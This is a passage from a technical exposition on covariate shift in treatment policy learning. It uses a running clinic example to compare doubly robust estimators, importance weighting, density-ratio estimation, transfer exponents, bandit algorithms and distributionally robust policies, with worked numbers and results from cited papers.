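
The added term uses the outcome model's errors on source records to estimate its average error in the target. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 2 for every treated patient, so the direct estimate for "treat everyone" is 2.0. This prediction is correct for younger patients but 3 too high for older ones. The correction is therefore 10 × 80 × (−3)/1,000 = −2.4, and the combined estimate is again −0.4.

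If the outcome model is right but the clinic uses a density ratio of 4 for older patients instead of 8, weighting alone gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The combined estimate stays at −0.4 because the outcome model's errors average zero in each group, so the correction is zero whatever the weights. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the weights are right. For the weights to be right, both the density ratio and the doctors' action probabilities must in general be right. Kato and colleagues warn that the usual doubly robust estimator, which corrects only for action shift, loses this protection when the contexts also shift. With the faulty outcome model, leaving out the density ratio would shrink the correction to −0.3 and give an estimate of 1.7.

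When the predicted effect and the density ratio are both slightly wrong, the combined estimator's error depends on the product of their errors. If the predicted effect on older patients is 0.3 too high and their density ratio is 10% too low, the direct method is off by 0.24 and weighting by 0.08, but the combination is off by only 0.024. In large samples, therefore, flexible models can be good enough even if their errors shrink slowly as the data grow. Kato and colleagues show that the combined estimator reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. They fit the models on one part of the data, evaluate them on the rest and then rotate the parts, so that a flexible model's predictions are never corrected using records it has memorised.

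*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) gives the first guarantees of this kind for finite samples. Lee and Ma study prediction and bound the squared error on the target by four times the product of the two errors, plus terms for sampling noise. If each error is about 0.06, for example, their product is about 0.004. The bound assumes that the model class contains the true relation between context and outcome.

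The paper also states a faster bound for models with a fixed number of parameters, and claims that it holds however inaccurate the first-stage estimates are. This cannot be right as stated, because if the estimated density ratio is zero everywhere, the source records drop out of the second stage, which then reproduces the first outcome model. If that model predicts an effect of +2 on older patients, the squared error in the target stays at 0.8 × 3² = 7.2, no matter how many records the clinic collects.

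### How the estimators compare in experiments

Kato and colleagues turned standard classification data sets into decision problems and split 800 examples into source and target sets with different contexts. The logged actions mixed the choices of a trained classifier with random ones. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimate of a new policy's value, averaged over 20 runs. For weighting, the table shows the better of two versions.

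| Data set and share of random actions | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satimage, 30% | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.107 |
| Satimage, 60% | 0.134 | 0.093 | 0.096 |
| Satimage, 100% | 0.336 | 0.022 | 0.154 |
| Vehicle, 30% | 0.038 | 0.568 | 0.029 |
| Vehicle, 60% | 0.095 | 0.576 | 0.019 |
| Vehicle, 100% | 0.213 | 0.233 | 0.037 |

The doubly robust estimator had the smallest error in only half of these cases, but its largest error was 0.154, compared with 0.336 for the direct method and 0.576 for weighting. That is a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows whether the outcome model or the weights will be wrong.

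It did even better at choosing policies. The policies it chose earned the highest target reward in all six cases. On the vehicle data with fully random logging, for example, the reward was 0.48, against 0.31 for the direct method and 0.28 for weighting. The comparison somewhat favors it, because the other methods used simpler regressions and the better version of weighting was not included.

Liu and colleagues simulated 512 source and 2,048 target individuals. Average regret was 40.6 for the direct method, 18.7 for weighting and 5.5 for the combination. Rewards under weighting also varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 against less than 1 for the other two. A second test used real contexts, with communities in New Jersey as the source and communities in other US states as the target, but simulated treatments and outcomes. Regret was 13.2 for the direct method, 11.0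 for weighting and 0.45 for the combination. The direct method's policies were close to random in both tests. Their mean squared difference from the oracle policy was 0.45 in the first and 0.50 in the second, and choosing by coin toss would give 0.5. The outcome model was evidently poor, so these tests show how much the correction helps when the direct method does badly.

### What weighting costs

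Weights that differ a lot waste data. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) applies a measure from simulation methods to this problem. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average with the same variance:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. For the clinic it is 6.44, so the 1,000 source patients provide about as much information as 155 equally weighted patients.

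Action shift reduces the effective sample further. When the doctors' records are used to evaluate "treat everyone", the mean squared value of the full weight u is 64, which leaves an effective sample of about 16. For "treat the younger only", it is 7.2, which leaves 139. The same records can therefore be adequate for evaluating one policy and nearly useless for another.

*JAWS* (2022) tested whether effective sample size predicts how a weighted method behaves in practice. The paper's method uses weights to build prediction intervals. As the shift grew, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals varied more from run to run. An unweighted method produced almost the same spread when there was no shift but the sample was cut to the effective size.

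When source data are reweighted, the effective sample size can fall steeply as the number of covariates grows, a danger that *Stratified Learning* (2021) emphasises. If ten independent covariates each have a mean squared weight of 1.5, their joint weight has a mean square of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, and 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 17.

A doubly robust estimator does not escape this cost. Kato and colleagues' lower limit on the large-sample variance is

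(1/n) E[u² σ²(x, a)] + (1/t) Var_Q(v(z)),

where the first average runs over source records, σ²(x, a) is the variance of the reward given context and action, and v(z) is the policy's average reward at z. With outcomes that have a standard deviation of 5, the first term is 1.6 for "treat everyone". With 1,000 target contexts, the second is about 0.001. The standard error is about 1.27, nearly all of it due to the ten older patients whom the doctors treated, so collecting more target contexts would not help.

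Even in a randomised trial, estimating the action probabilities can work better than using the known ones. Suppose each of 100 older patients had an even chance of treatment and 56 happened to receive it. Weights based on the known probability make those 56 represent 112 patients, while weights based on the observed share make them represent 100. Kato and colleagues prove that estimated probabilities give a lower large-sample variance, though only under smoothness conditions that may fail in practice.

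The effective sample size can be misleading. A sample of 20 source patients has a 12% chance of including no older patients. All 20 would then have the same weight of 0.22, so the formula would give the maximum of 20, even though the sample has no data on most of the target. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.22 when it should be close to 1.

### Estimating the density ratio and limiting the weights

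The clinic can calculate w(x) by counting patients, but with many covariates it needs a model. One approach is to train a classifier to tell source contexts from target ones. If the source and target samples are the same size, an older patient has a 1/9 probability of coming from the source, and (8/9)/(1/9) gives the correct ratio of 8.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe several alternatives. Moment matching chooses weights that give the source and target the same averages, such as the same mean age. A few matching averages do not guarantee the right ratio: if the source is an equal mix of 20-, 50- and 80-year-olds and everyone in the target is 50, the mean ages already match without any weights. Kernel mean matching compares a much richer set of averages. Least-squares importance fitting looks for the function ŵ with the smallest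 average squared distance from w under P. That seems to require knowing w, but expanding the square leaves

E_P[ŵ(x)²] − 2 E_Q[ŵ(x)] + a constant,

and an analyst can estimate both averages from samples. For the clinic's older patients, the expression is 0.1ŵ² − 1.6ŵ, which is smallest at ŵ = 8.

All these methods become much less accurate when source and target are far apart. Telescoping estimation therefore builds a chain of intermediate data sets and multiplies the ratios between neighbouring sets. For example, if 10% of source patients and 80% of target patients are older, intermediate sets with 20% and 40% older patients would make the ratio for older patients 2 at each step, instead of 8 in a single step.

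Large weights make estimates unstable even when the weights are correct. For bounded losses, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the mean squared weight controls the variance. To reduce this instability, analysts often shrink the weights by clipping them at a maximum, raising them to a power below 1, or using relative weights, which divide Q(x) by a mixture of P(x) and Q(x). Shrinking them biases the estimates towards the source. The next table applies each method to the clinic that must treat everyone alike, using the true effects and dividing by the total weight.

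| Weights | Older patients' share after weighting | Effective sample from 1,000 | Estimated value of "treat everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| Square root of w | 40% | 500 | 0.8 |
| w clipped at 3 | 60% | 265 | 0.2 |
| Relative, 10% target in the mixture | 68% | 208 | −0.05 |
| Full w | 80% | 155 | −0.4 |

Only the last two lead to the right choice, which is to treat nobody. A clinic that clipped its weights at 3 would get a stable estimate with the wrong sign.

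Cross-validation can help to choose between models or amounts of shrinkage, but the held-out errors need weights too. Of the two treatment-effect models described earlier, B fits the source slightly better than A, so ordinary cross-validation favours it. But B is badly wrong about older patients, and weighted cross-validation clearly favours A. In theory, weighted validation is nearly unbiased if the weights are right, though Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which weighted estimates of the error were consistently too low.

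### When plain fitting is enough

Weighting is unnecessary if the outcome model has the right form. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true relation between context and outcome, ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data has a target error of order

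Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of source and target, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Under regularity conditions and with enough data, no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case near a given parameter value. Shimodaira's result for correct models compared only weighted estimators in the limit of large samples, whereas this one covers finite samples and every other method.

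In a linear model with a noise variance of 1, the Fisher information is the matrix of average products of the features. Suppose the effect of treatment depends linearly on two independent measurements with mean 0 and variance 1 in the target. If the source has the same distribution, I_S and I_T are both the identity, and the trace of I_S⁻¹I_T is 2. If the second measurement instead has a standard deviation of only 0.1 among source patients, its entry in I_S drops to 0.01, the variance of its estimated slope becomes 100 times as large, and the trace rises to 1 + 1/0.01 = 101. With 1,000 records, the error rises from about 0.002 to about 0.1, and the clinic would need about 50,000 records to bring it back to 0.002.

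That is a real loss, but weighting would make it far worse. If the measurements follow normal distributions, the density ratio has no upper limit and its mean square is infinite, so importance weighting fails while plain regression still works. Plain regression does not need records from every part of the target because the slopes it learns in one region apply everywhere. Lee and Ma's bound for parametric models swaps the two matrices, which gives 1.01 here, as if the shift had made the problem easier.

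Ge and colleagues show that when the model has the wrong form, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data, while the weighted version finds the best fit for the target. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio, and their proof that it is optimal covers only specially constructed cases.

If the clinic estimates a separate effect for each age group, weighting changes nothing, because all older patients have the same weight. If it estimates a single effect for all patients, the estimate is 1.7 without weights and −0.4 with them.

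A policy can be restricted even when the outcome model is not. A clinic that must treat everyone alike can still estimate the effects by age with plain regression, average them over its target patients and find that treating everyone would do harm. The clinic needs the target contexts to choose the rule, but not to fit the outcome model.

The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers models with a fixed number of parameters and enough data to determine them. They argue that it is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any relation, but they acknowledge that plain fitting is provably suboptimal for some more flexible classes. A model can also be nearly right on average in the source but badly wrong in contexts that are rare there, as model B is.

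### Weights fade in long-trained neural networks

Another difficulty is that weighting can lose much of its effect on flexible models as training continues, which researchers first documented in image and text classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made errors on one class count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. The importance weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images that a network labelled "dog" no longer clearly depended on them. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

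Stopping training early preserved part of the effect of weighting, as did L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions where weighting did not, so Byrd and Lipton suggest subsampling as an alternative for large data sets. In the clinic, that would mean discarding most of the younger patients' records.

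Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why this happens. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its outputs. The loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly like exp(−sγ), where s is the scale of the outputs and γ is the example's margin, its distance from the decision boundary at a fixed scale. Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing sγ by ln 256 ≈ 5.5, which matters when sγ is 10 but hardly at all when it is 1,000. Over time, the examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies, whatever their weights. For linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that weights affect only the speed of convergence if the model can separate the classes, but change the final solution if it cannot. L2 regularisation helps because it keeps the scale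 from growing.

The effect of importance weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton's language model needed more than 100 passes through the training data before its predictions settled, while practitioners typically fine-tuned such models for three or four. The weights may therefore still matter in ordinary use, but their effect depends on when training stops, and practitioners don't usually choose that point based on the density ratio.

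Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment and again found that the effect of importance weighting vanished, this time after about 230 passes. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect, but only when the classes were balanced.

Both studies mostly weighted classes, which corrects for label shift. Vo added a test of covariate shift in which networks had to tell animals from vehicles while the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, changed. All three methods scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even though one had trained on data without any shift, so the test is little help in judging weighting. The underlying problem with weighting still applies to covariate shift. A network that fits every source record exactly has zero loss under any set of weights, so changing the network cannot lower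 the weighted loss.

### Loss tilting

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, propose a correction that never estimates the density ratio. The learner fits the sum of two functions, f and b, to the source outcomes, with a penalty on b at the target contexts:

(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) + b(x_i) − r_i)² + (λ/t) Σ_j b(z_j)².

The method then discards b and uses f. The auxiliary function b can absorb patterns in contexts that are common only in the source. The penalty on b is high where target contexts are common, so f has to fit the outcomes there by itself.

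If b is flexible enough, this amounts to fitting f with a weight of P(x)Q(x)/(P(x) + λQ(x)) on the squared error in each context. Suppose the clinic restricts f to a single effect for everyone. With λ = 1, older patients receive 35% of the total weight and the fitted effect is +0.94. With λ = 0.1, they receive 69% and the effect is −0.08. As λ approaches zero, their share of the weight approaches the target's 80% and the effect approaches −0.4, while a very large λ reproduces the unweighted source fit. The penalty has the same trade-off as clipping, since a smaller λ brings the fit closer to the target but makes the estimate noisier.

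In simulated regressions where f was too simple for the true relation, the method predicted target outcomes better than importance weighting, even when weighting used the exact density ratio. It also improved a small image classifier trained on clean pictures and tested on darker, blurrier ones, when the shift was at least moderate. But the image test did not compare the method with importance weighting, the neural-network experiments used some labelled target data to choose λ, and none of the experiments involved policies.

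Yamamoto and Wainwright emphasise that the correction stays bounded even when source and target have no contexts in common. But the implied weight is then zero everywhere, so the method learns nothing about the target. The method may not solve the problem of fading weights either, because if f alone can fit every source record, the loss reaches zero with b = 0 and the target contexts have no influence. Both neural-network experiments used a deliberately small f.

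### Which failures can weighting repair?

Weighting helps most when a restricted policy class forces compromises. In the clinic example, it changes the chosen policy from treating everyone to treating nobody. Weighting also helps when training stops at an approximate optimum. "Treat everyone" is within 0.1 of the best source value but 0.8 below the best weighted value, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.1 could accept it before weighting but would reject it afterward.

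Reweighting cannot make up for a shortage of data. In the trial with only 100 older patients, the estimated effect on that group is as likely to have the wrong sign with weights as without.

Hidden confounding can cause larger errors after weighting. In the earlier example, where doctors treated older patients only if they were robust, the treatment appeared to add 3 points for older patients. The clinic would then estimate the benefit of treating everyone in the source at 2.1 points, when the true benefit is 1.7. Weighting to match the target raises the estimate to 2.8, but the true benefit there is −0.4.

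Target contexts that are missing from the source have no records to weight. In the example where only the younger source patients walk in, "treat the younger" and "treat the walk-ins" both have a weighted value of 0.2, but their true target values are 0.4 and −0.2. The correct weights average only 0.5 over the source records because half of the target patients have no counterpart in the source.

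## How much is source data worth once target data can be gathered?

A clinic that starts treating its own patients soon has data on their outcomes. It can combine these data with the source records and may want to know how many target outcomes those records can replace.

With two age groups, one target record for older patients is worth eight source records, however much data the clinic collects. That number can rise as the data grow if patients are described by continuous measurements instead. A learner with more records bases each decision on a smaller neighbourhood of similar patients, and the source may have very few patients in some of those neighbourhoods.

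### The transfer exponent

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how quickly this happens. Let B(x, r) be the ball of all contexts within distance r of x, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ C r^γ Q(B(x, r))

for essentially every target context x and every radius r. The exponent is 0 if the density ratio has an upper limit, as it does for the two age groups. It is infinite if some target contexts lie outside the source's support.

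Suppose a severity score x runs from −1 to 1 and is uniform in the target. The source hospital refers most patients with middling scores elsewhere, so its density is 1.5x², which is zero at x = 0. The share of patients scoring within r of 0 is r in the target and r³ in the source. The source share is r² times the target share, so γ = 2. For r = 0.1, the shares are 10% in the target and 0.1% in the source. For r = 0.01, they are 1% and 0.0001%.

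The density ratio has no upper limit here, and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.90, less than the 1.36 for the two age groups, although the source covers patients with scores near 0 much less well.

The transfer exponent γ can be finite even when no density ratio exists. If source contexts fill a square and target contexts lie on a line through it, a ball of radius r around a target context has source probability proportional to r² and target probability proportional to r, so γ = 1. If source and target are swapped, γ is infinite, because data from the line leave most of the square uncovered.

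### Converting source records into target records

Kpotufe and Martinet's main result concerns classifiers trained on n_P labelled source records and n_Q labelled target records. In the worst case, the best achievable excess error, which is regret when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, is of order

(n_P^e + n_Q)^(−s(1 + μ)/(2s + d)), where e = (2s + d)/(2s + d + γ).

Here d is the number of covariates. With smoothness s, between 0 and 1, the probability of a label changes by at most a constant times r^s over a distance r. With margin exponent μ, the share of target contexts where this probability is within δ of one half, but not equal to it, is at most a constant times δ^μ. The formula also assumes that target contexts are spread fairly evenly. Without that assumption, 2s + d becomes 2s + sμ + d throughout.

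The n_P source records therefore count as about n_P^e target records. For the severity score, d = 1 and γ = 2, so with s = 1 the exponent e is 3/5. Ignoring constant factors, the exchange rate is:

| Source records | Equivalent target records | Source records per target record |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 15,800 | 631 |

We can check the middle row by estimating the average outcome at a score of 0 from patients within 0.1 of it. Of 100,000 source patients, 0.1%, or 100, are that close. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.1, about as large as the error from using patients whose scores differ by up to 0.1. Using a wider range of scores would increase this second error, while a narrower range would include fewer patients and increase the standard error. A sample of 1,000 target patients also has 100 in this range,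 so it gives the same accuracy.

A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the pooled records achieves the rate without estimating density ratios. In the worst case, no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even when given both context distributions exactly, so more target contexts without outcomes cannot improve the rate.

Target outcomes start to make a large difference once n_Q exceeds about n_P^e, but a clinic rarely knows γ. Kpotufe and Martinet adapt an earlier procedure that requests the outcome for a target context only if too few of its nearest neighbours already have outcomes. It achieves nearly the same rate without knowing γ, and probably makes no requests if the pool of target contexts is smaller than about n_P^(d/(d + γ)). With 100,000 source records of the severity score, that threshold is only about 46 contexts, but target outcomes add little until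 there are about 1,000, so the procedure may request outcomes that hardly help.

### Coverage at one point and on average

The transfer exponent depends on the worst-covered target context, but the source hospital lacks patients only near a score of 0. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, average over target contexts instead:

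ρ_h(P, Q) = the average of 1/P(B(x, h)) over target contexts x.

An estimate based on source records within h of x has a variance proportional to 1/(n_P P(B(x, h))), so its average variance over the target is proportional to ρ_h/n_P. For the severity score with h = 0.1, ρ_h is about 90, compared with about 10 if source scores were uniform. At a score of 0, 1/P(B(x, h)) is about 1,000. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (2023) uses a similar measure for source contexts that form a Markov chain, in which each context depends on the one before.

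As h shrinks, ρ_h grows like 1/h² for the severity score, whereas 1/P(B(0, h)) grows like 1/h³. If we balance the average variance against the error from using patients up to h away, 100,000 source records are worth about 5,600 target records for predicting outcomes across the whole target population.

Even that is too low for a learner that uses a wide neighbourhood near 0 and narrower ones elsewhere. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) reports a rate by Zhou and Yang (2025) for a uniform target and a source density that vanishes as a power of x. That rate implies a mean squared error here of about n_P^(−3/5) from source records, compared with n_Q^(−2/3) from target records, so the 100,000 source records are worth about 31,600 target records.

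For a policy, the value of source data also depends on where the best action changes. If treatment helps patients with scores above 0 and harms those below, the clinic has to locate the cut-off where it has the least source data, so the figure of 1,000 target records applies. If the cut-off is at 0.5, where the source density is 0.375 and the target density is 0.5, the same source records are worth about 75,000 target records. The clinic still knows little about patients near 0, but a rough estimate is enough to show that treatment harms them.

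### When two samples are better than either alone

In many results of this kind, combining the samples gives about the same error as using the better one alone. Zamolodtchikov identifies cases where the combination is much better. The analysis uses a transfer function,

T(g) = the average of p(x)^(−g) over target contexts,

where p is the source density. The largest g for which T(g) is finite, or the limit of such values, is the integrability index g*. Unlike the transfer exponent, a larger index means better coverage. The index can also be informative when contexts have no upper limit, a case in which the transfer exponent is infinite.

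With source data alone, the mean squared error shrinks at the slower of the rates n_P^(−g*) and n_P^(−2s/(2s + d)), up to logarithmic factors. The theory assumes that the densities and the outcome function are bounded, and that the outcome function has smoothness s of at most 1. The probability of any small ball of radius r must also be roughly r^d times the density at its centre. Exponential distributions satisfy this last condition, but normal distributions do not, and neither do densities that vanish at a point, such as that of the severity score.

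Suppose a blood marker follows an exponential distribution in both populations, with a mean twice as high in the target. Then g* = 1/2, and with s = 1 the error is about n_P^(−1/2) from source records alone and n_Q^(−2/3) from target records alone. A million source records would give an error of about 0.001, as would 31,600 target records. Using both sets together would reduce the error to about n_P^(−1/3) × n_Q^(−1/3), or 0.0003. Reaching that error with records from only one population would take 10 million source records or about 178,000 target records.

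The samples complement each other because source records are denser up to about four times the target's mean marker level, and target records are denser above it. Only 1.6% of target patients are above that level, but they account for much of the error when the clinic uses source data alone. Zamolodtchikov's estimator chooses the number of neighbours separately for each sample and each context, so it relies more on whichever sample has more data nearby.

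### Can a smooth outcome function make up for poor coverage?

If outcomes vary very smoothly, a learner can fit curves to the data and use patients whose contexts are further from the target. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) show in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* that this can greatly increase the value of source data. They estimate the average outcome at one target context when target contexts lie close to a smooth surface with few dimensions, such as images of one person's handwriting within a large collection of images. The source has D dimensions and the surface has d. They assume, among other things, that the source density is positive and varies smoothly near the target context being estimated.

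If the target contexts lie exactly on the surface, n_P source records are worth about n_P^((2s + d)/(2s + D)) target records. For s up to 1, this matches the earlier formula with γ = D − d, but Wang and colleagues allow any positive s. With D = 10 and d = 2, a million source records are worth 100 target records if s = 1 and about 2,150 if s = 4.

Real contexts rarely lie exactly on a surface. Let ρ be the greatest distance of any target context from the surface, and let n_eff be the number of target records plus the target equivalent of the source records. If ρ is well below n_eff^(−1/(2s + d)), the rate is the same as if ρ were zero. Above that threshold, each target record is worth about ρ^(−(D − d)) source records. In the example with s = 1 and 900 target records, n_eff is 1,000 and the threshold is about 0.18, on a scale where each target coordinate runs from −1 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, one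 target record is worth about 256 source records.

Smoothness helps here because the source covers the area around the surface. It cannot help when part of the target has almost no source data nearby. *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) proves this for estimates of an average outcome in the target. In that setting, the learner has n source outcomes and no target outcomes, as when a clinic estimates the value of treating everyone before it has treated anyone.

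Viel's measure of coverage is a number c between 0 and 1 for which the integrals of q²/p^c and q/p^(c/2) are finite, where p and q are the source and target densities. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, densities with bounded derivatives of every order, and an outcome function with bounded derivatives up to any chosen order. It allows the two integrals to grow as the noise and the derivatives of the outcome function shrink, up to a fixed limit on their product. No estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below a constant times 1/(n^c (ln n)²), however many derivatives the outcome function has. With good coverage, c = 1 and the error can shrink at nearly the usual rate of 1/n.

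Suppose the mean of the blood marker is four times as high in the target as in the source, so that c cannot reach 1/2. Among a million source patients, the highest marker level is typically about 14 times the source mean, and about 3% of target patients are above it. Even if the clinic knows that the outcome function is smooth, it cannot infer from this what happens to patients far above that level. The clinic would need 16 times as many source records to halve the share of target patients above the highest source level.

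### Learning while treating patients

A clinic that gathers target outcomes by treating patients also pays for its mistakes along the way. Cai, Cai and Li (2022), in *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, study a learner that starts with n_P source records and then chooses actions for n_Q target patients. In the worst case, the lowest achievable total regret is of order

n_Q × (n_Q + (κ n_P)^e)^(−s(1 + μ)/(2s + d)),

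with the same e as before. The exploration coefficient κ is the number of actions times the lowest probability with which the source policy took any action in any target context. If doctors treated only a tenth of older patients, κ = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so 1,000 records count as 200.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, average rewards have smoothness s of at most 1, and the target density is neither very high nor very low on its support. The margin exponent μ now applies to the gap between the best action and the next best, and sμ can be at most d. The next table shows the formula's values for 1,000 target patients with d = s = μ = 1, ignoring constant factors.

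| Source data | Equivalent target records | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 100,000 records, γ = 2, κ = 0.2 | 381 | 8.1 |
| 100,000 records, γ = 2, κ = 1 | 1,000 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 records, γ = 0, κ = 1 | 100,000 | 0.5 |

The rate would not improve even if the learner could see the reward every action would have produced, because the main difficulty is estimating rewards in poorly covered contexts. If the source policy never tried some actions, κ is zero and source data cannot improve the worst-case rate. For example, a clinic with three treatments that knew everything about one of them would still have to learn which of the other two is better.

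The algorithm of Cai and colleagues achieves this rate by dividing the context space into bins:

1. It starts with one bin that covers all contexts and treats every action as a candidate.
2. For each new patient, it finds their bin and estimates each candidate's reward from the source and target records there.
3. It tries the candidates in turn and drops any whose plausible rewards all fall below those of another candidate.
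4. It stops testing an action when the statistical uncertainty is no larger than the possible variation in rewards within the bin. Source records count towards this limit, so some actions need no new trials.
5. If several actions remain when testing ends, it halves the bin along every dimension and passes them on to the smaller bins.

This version requires s, γ and κ as inputs. No algorithm can adapt to an unknown s in general, so Cai and colleagues add the assumption that at least one action's rewards stay about equally rough at every scale. A second version can then estimate s from the data, though its regret is larger by a logarithmic factor. It also requires that the source policy took every action reasonably often.

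In simulations with two covariates, a uniform target density and a source density that fell to zero at the centre, the first version had lower regret than a standard algorithm that used no source data. The advantage grew with more source records and shrank as γ increased. The simulated data were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, so the results don't show how often those assumptions hold in real clinics.

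The mix of patients can also change at an unknown time while a clinic is learning. *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2020) shows that a learner does not need to detect the change. For each patient, the algorithm uses the smallest bin of width r that contains at least about 1/r² earlier patients. After 100,000 patients from the severity-score source, the bins would be about 0.1 wide near a score of 0 and a few hundredths wide near 0.5, ignoring constants. If many patients with scores near 0 then arrive, the bins there shrink.

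The algorithm discards actions whose estimated reward is clearly below the best in the bin and chooses at random among the rest. It needs to know a limit on how fast rewards vary with the context (s = 1), but it doesn't need to know γ, μ or when the change happened. Suk and Kpotufe do not require target contexts to be spread evenly. With d = s = μ = 1 and γ = 2, their exponent is 2/3, so 100,000 earlier patients count as about 2,150 new ones. With several past changes, a weighted average of the transfer exponents replaces γ.

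The algorithm can safely discard actions permanently under covariate shift because the best action in each context does not change. If a new standard of care made a treatment the best option in a bin where the algorithm had discarded it, the algorithm would not try it again there.

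## What if the target contexts are unknown or outside the source data?

A clinic that publishes a treatment policy for others to use may not know which patients it will be applied to, and some may be unlike any in the clinic's records. If only the mix of patients is uncertain, the clinic can choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the possible mixes. If some patients may be unlike any in its records, the clinic can design the policy to make no recommendation for them.

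### Choosing for the worst population

Let U be the set of target distributions that the clinic considers possible, and Π the policy class. Distributionally robust policy learning looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value:

max over π in Π of [ min over Q in U of V(π, Q) ].

U is often a divergence ball, the set of all distributions whose divergence from the source is at most some radius ρ. For example, a chi-squared ball of radius 5.44 contains every population in which at most 80% of patients are older.

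If the clinic must treat everyone alike, "treat everyone" has a value of −0.4 in the worst of these populations, and "treat nobody" has a value of 0 in all of them. The robust choice is therefore to treat nobody, which gives up a value of 1.7 in the source. If the clinic may use age, "treat the younger only" has the highest worst-case value, 0.4. It is also the best policy in the source, so the robust choice loses no value there.

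The next table shows how the choice changes with the size of the ball when the clinic must treat everyone alike.

| Largest older share in the set | Chi-squared radius | Worst value of "treat everyone" | Robust choice | Value given up in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.8 | Treat everyone | 0 |
| 60% | 2.78 | 0.2 | Treat everyone | 0 |
| 70% | 4.00 | −0.1 | Treat nobody | 1.7 |
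| 80% | 5.44 | −0.4 | Treat nobody | 1.7 |

The loss from guarding against a shift jumps from 0 to 1.7 once the set includes populations in which more than two-thirds of patients are older. If the clinic guards against a population with 70% older patients and the target turns out to have 60%, it forgoes a benefit of 0.2 per patient.

The choice also depends on how the learner scores a policy. Mandal scores each policy by comparing it with its opposite, as Mo and colleagues do. In the earlier comparison, this score led the clinic to treat everyone. The score equals 2V(π, Q) minus the average effect of treatment under Q. The subtracted term varies between populations, so it can change which policy has the best worst case. A clinic that wants to avoid doing worse than no treatment should therefore use V instead, and Mandal says the method extends to V.

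### Which populations belong in the set?

Mo and colleagues limit the size of the density ratio w(x). In the simplest version, w(x) can be at most c in any context. The worst-case value is then the average reward of the worst-off 1/c of source patients, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. If c = 8 and the policy is "treat everyone", the worst-off eighth consists of all the older patients, who make up 10% of the source, and younger patients who make up another 2.5%. Their average reward is (0.1 × (−1) + 0.025 × 2)/0.125 = −0.4, as before.

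A computer does not have to search through distributions to find this value. If g(x) is the policy's average reward at x, the worst-case value equals the maximum over a single number η of

η − c E_P[max(η − g(x), 0)].

For the clinic, the maximum is at η = 2, which gives 2 − 8 × 0.1 × 3 = −0.4.

Such a ball can include implausible populations when patients differ in many ways. Suppose half of the younger patients gain 4 from treatment and half gain nothing, and the records distinguish the two groups. The set with c = 8 then includes a population in which 80% of patients are older and all the younger patients gain nothing. This lowers the worst-case value of "treat everyone" to −0.8. Mandal also considers a narrower set that varies the proportions of known subgroups but keeps the mix of patients within each subgroup fixed. If the subgroups are the two age groups and the older share can be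 at most 80%, the worst-case value stays at −0.4. This set protects only against changes in the proportions of the subgroups that the analyst defined.

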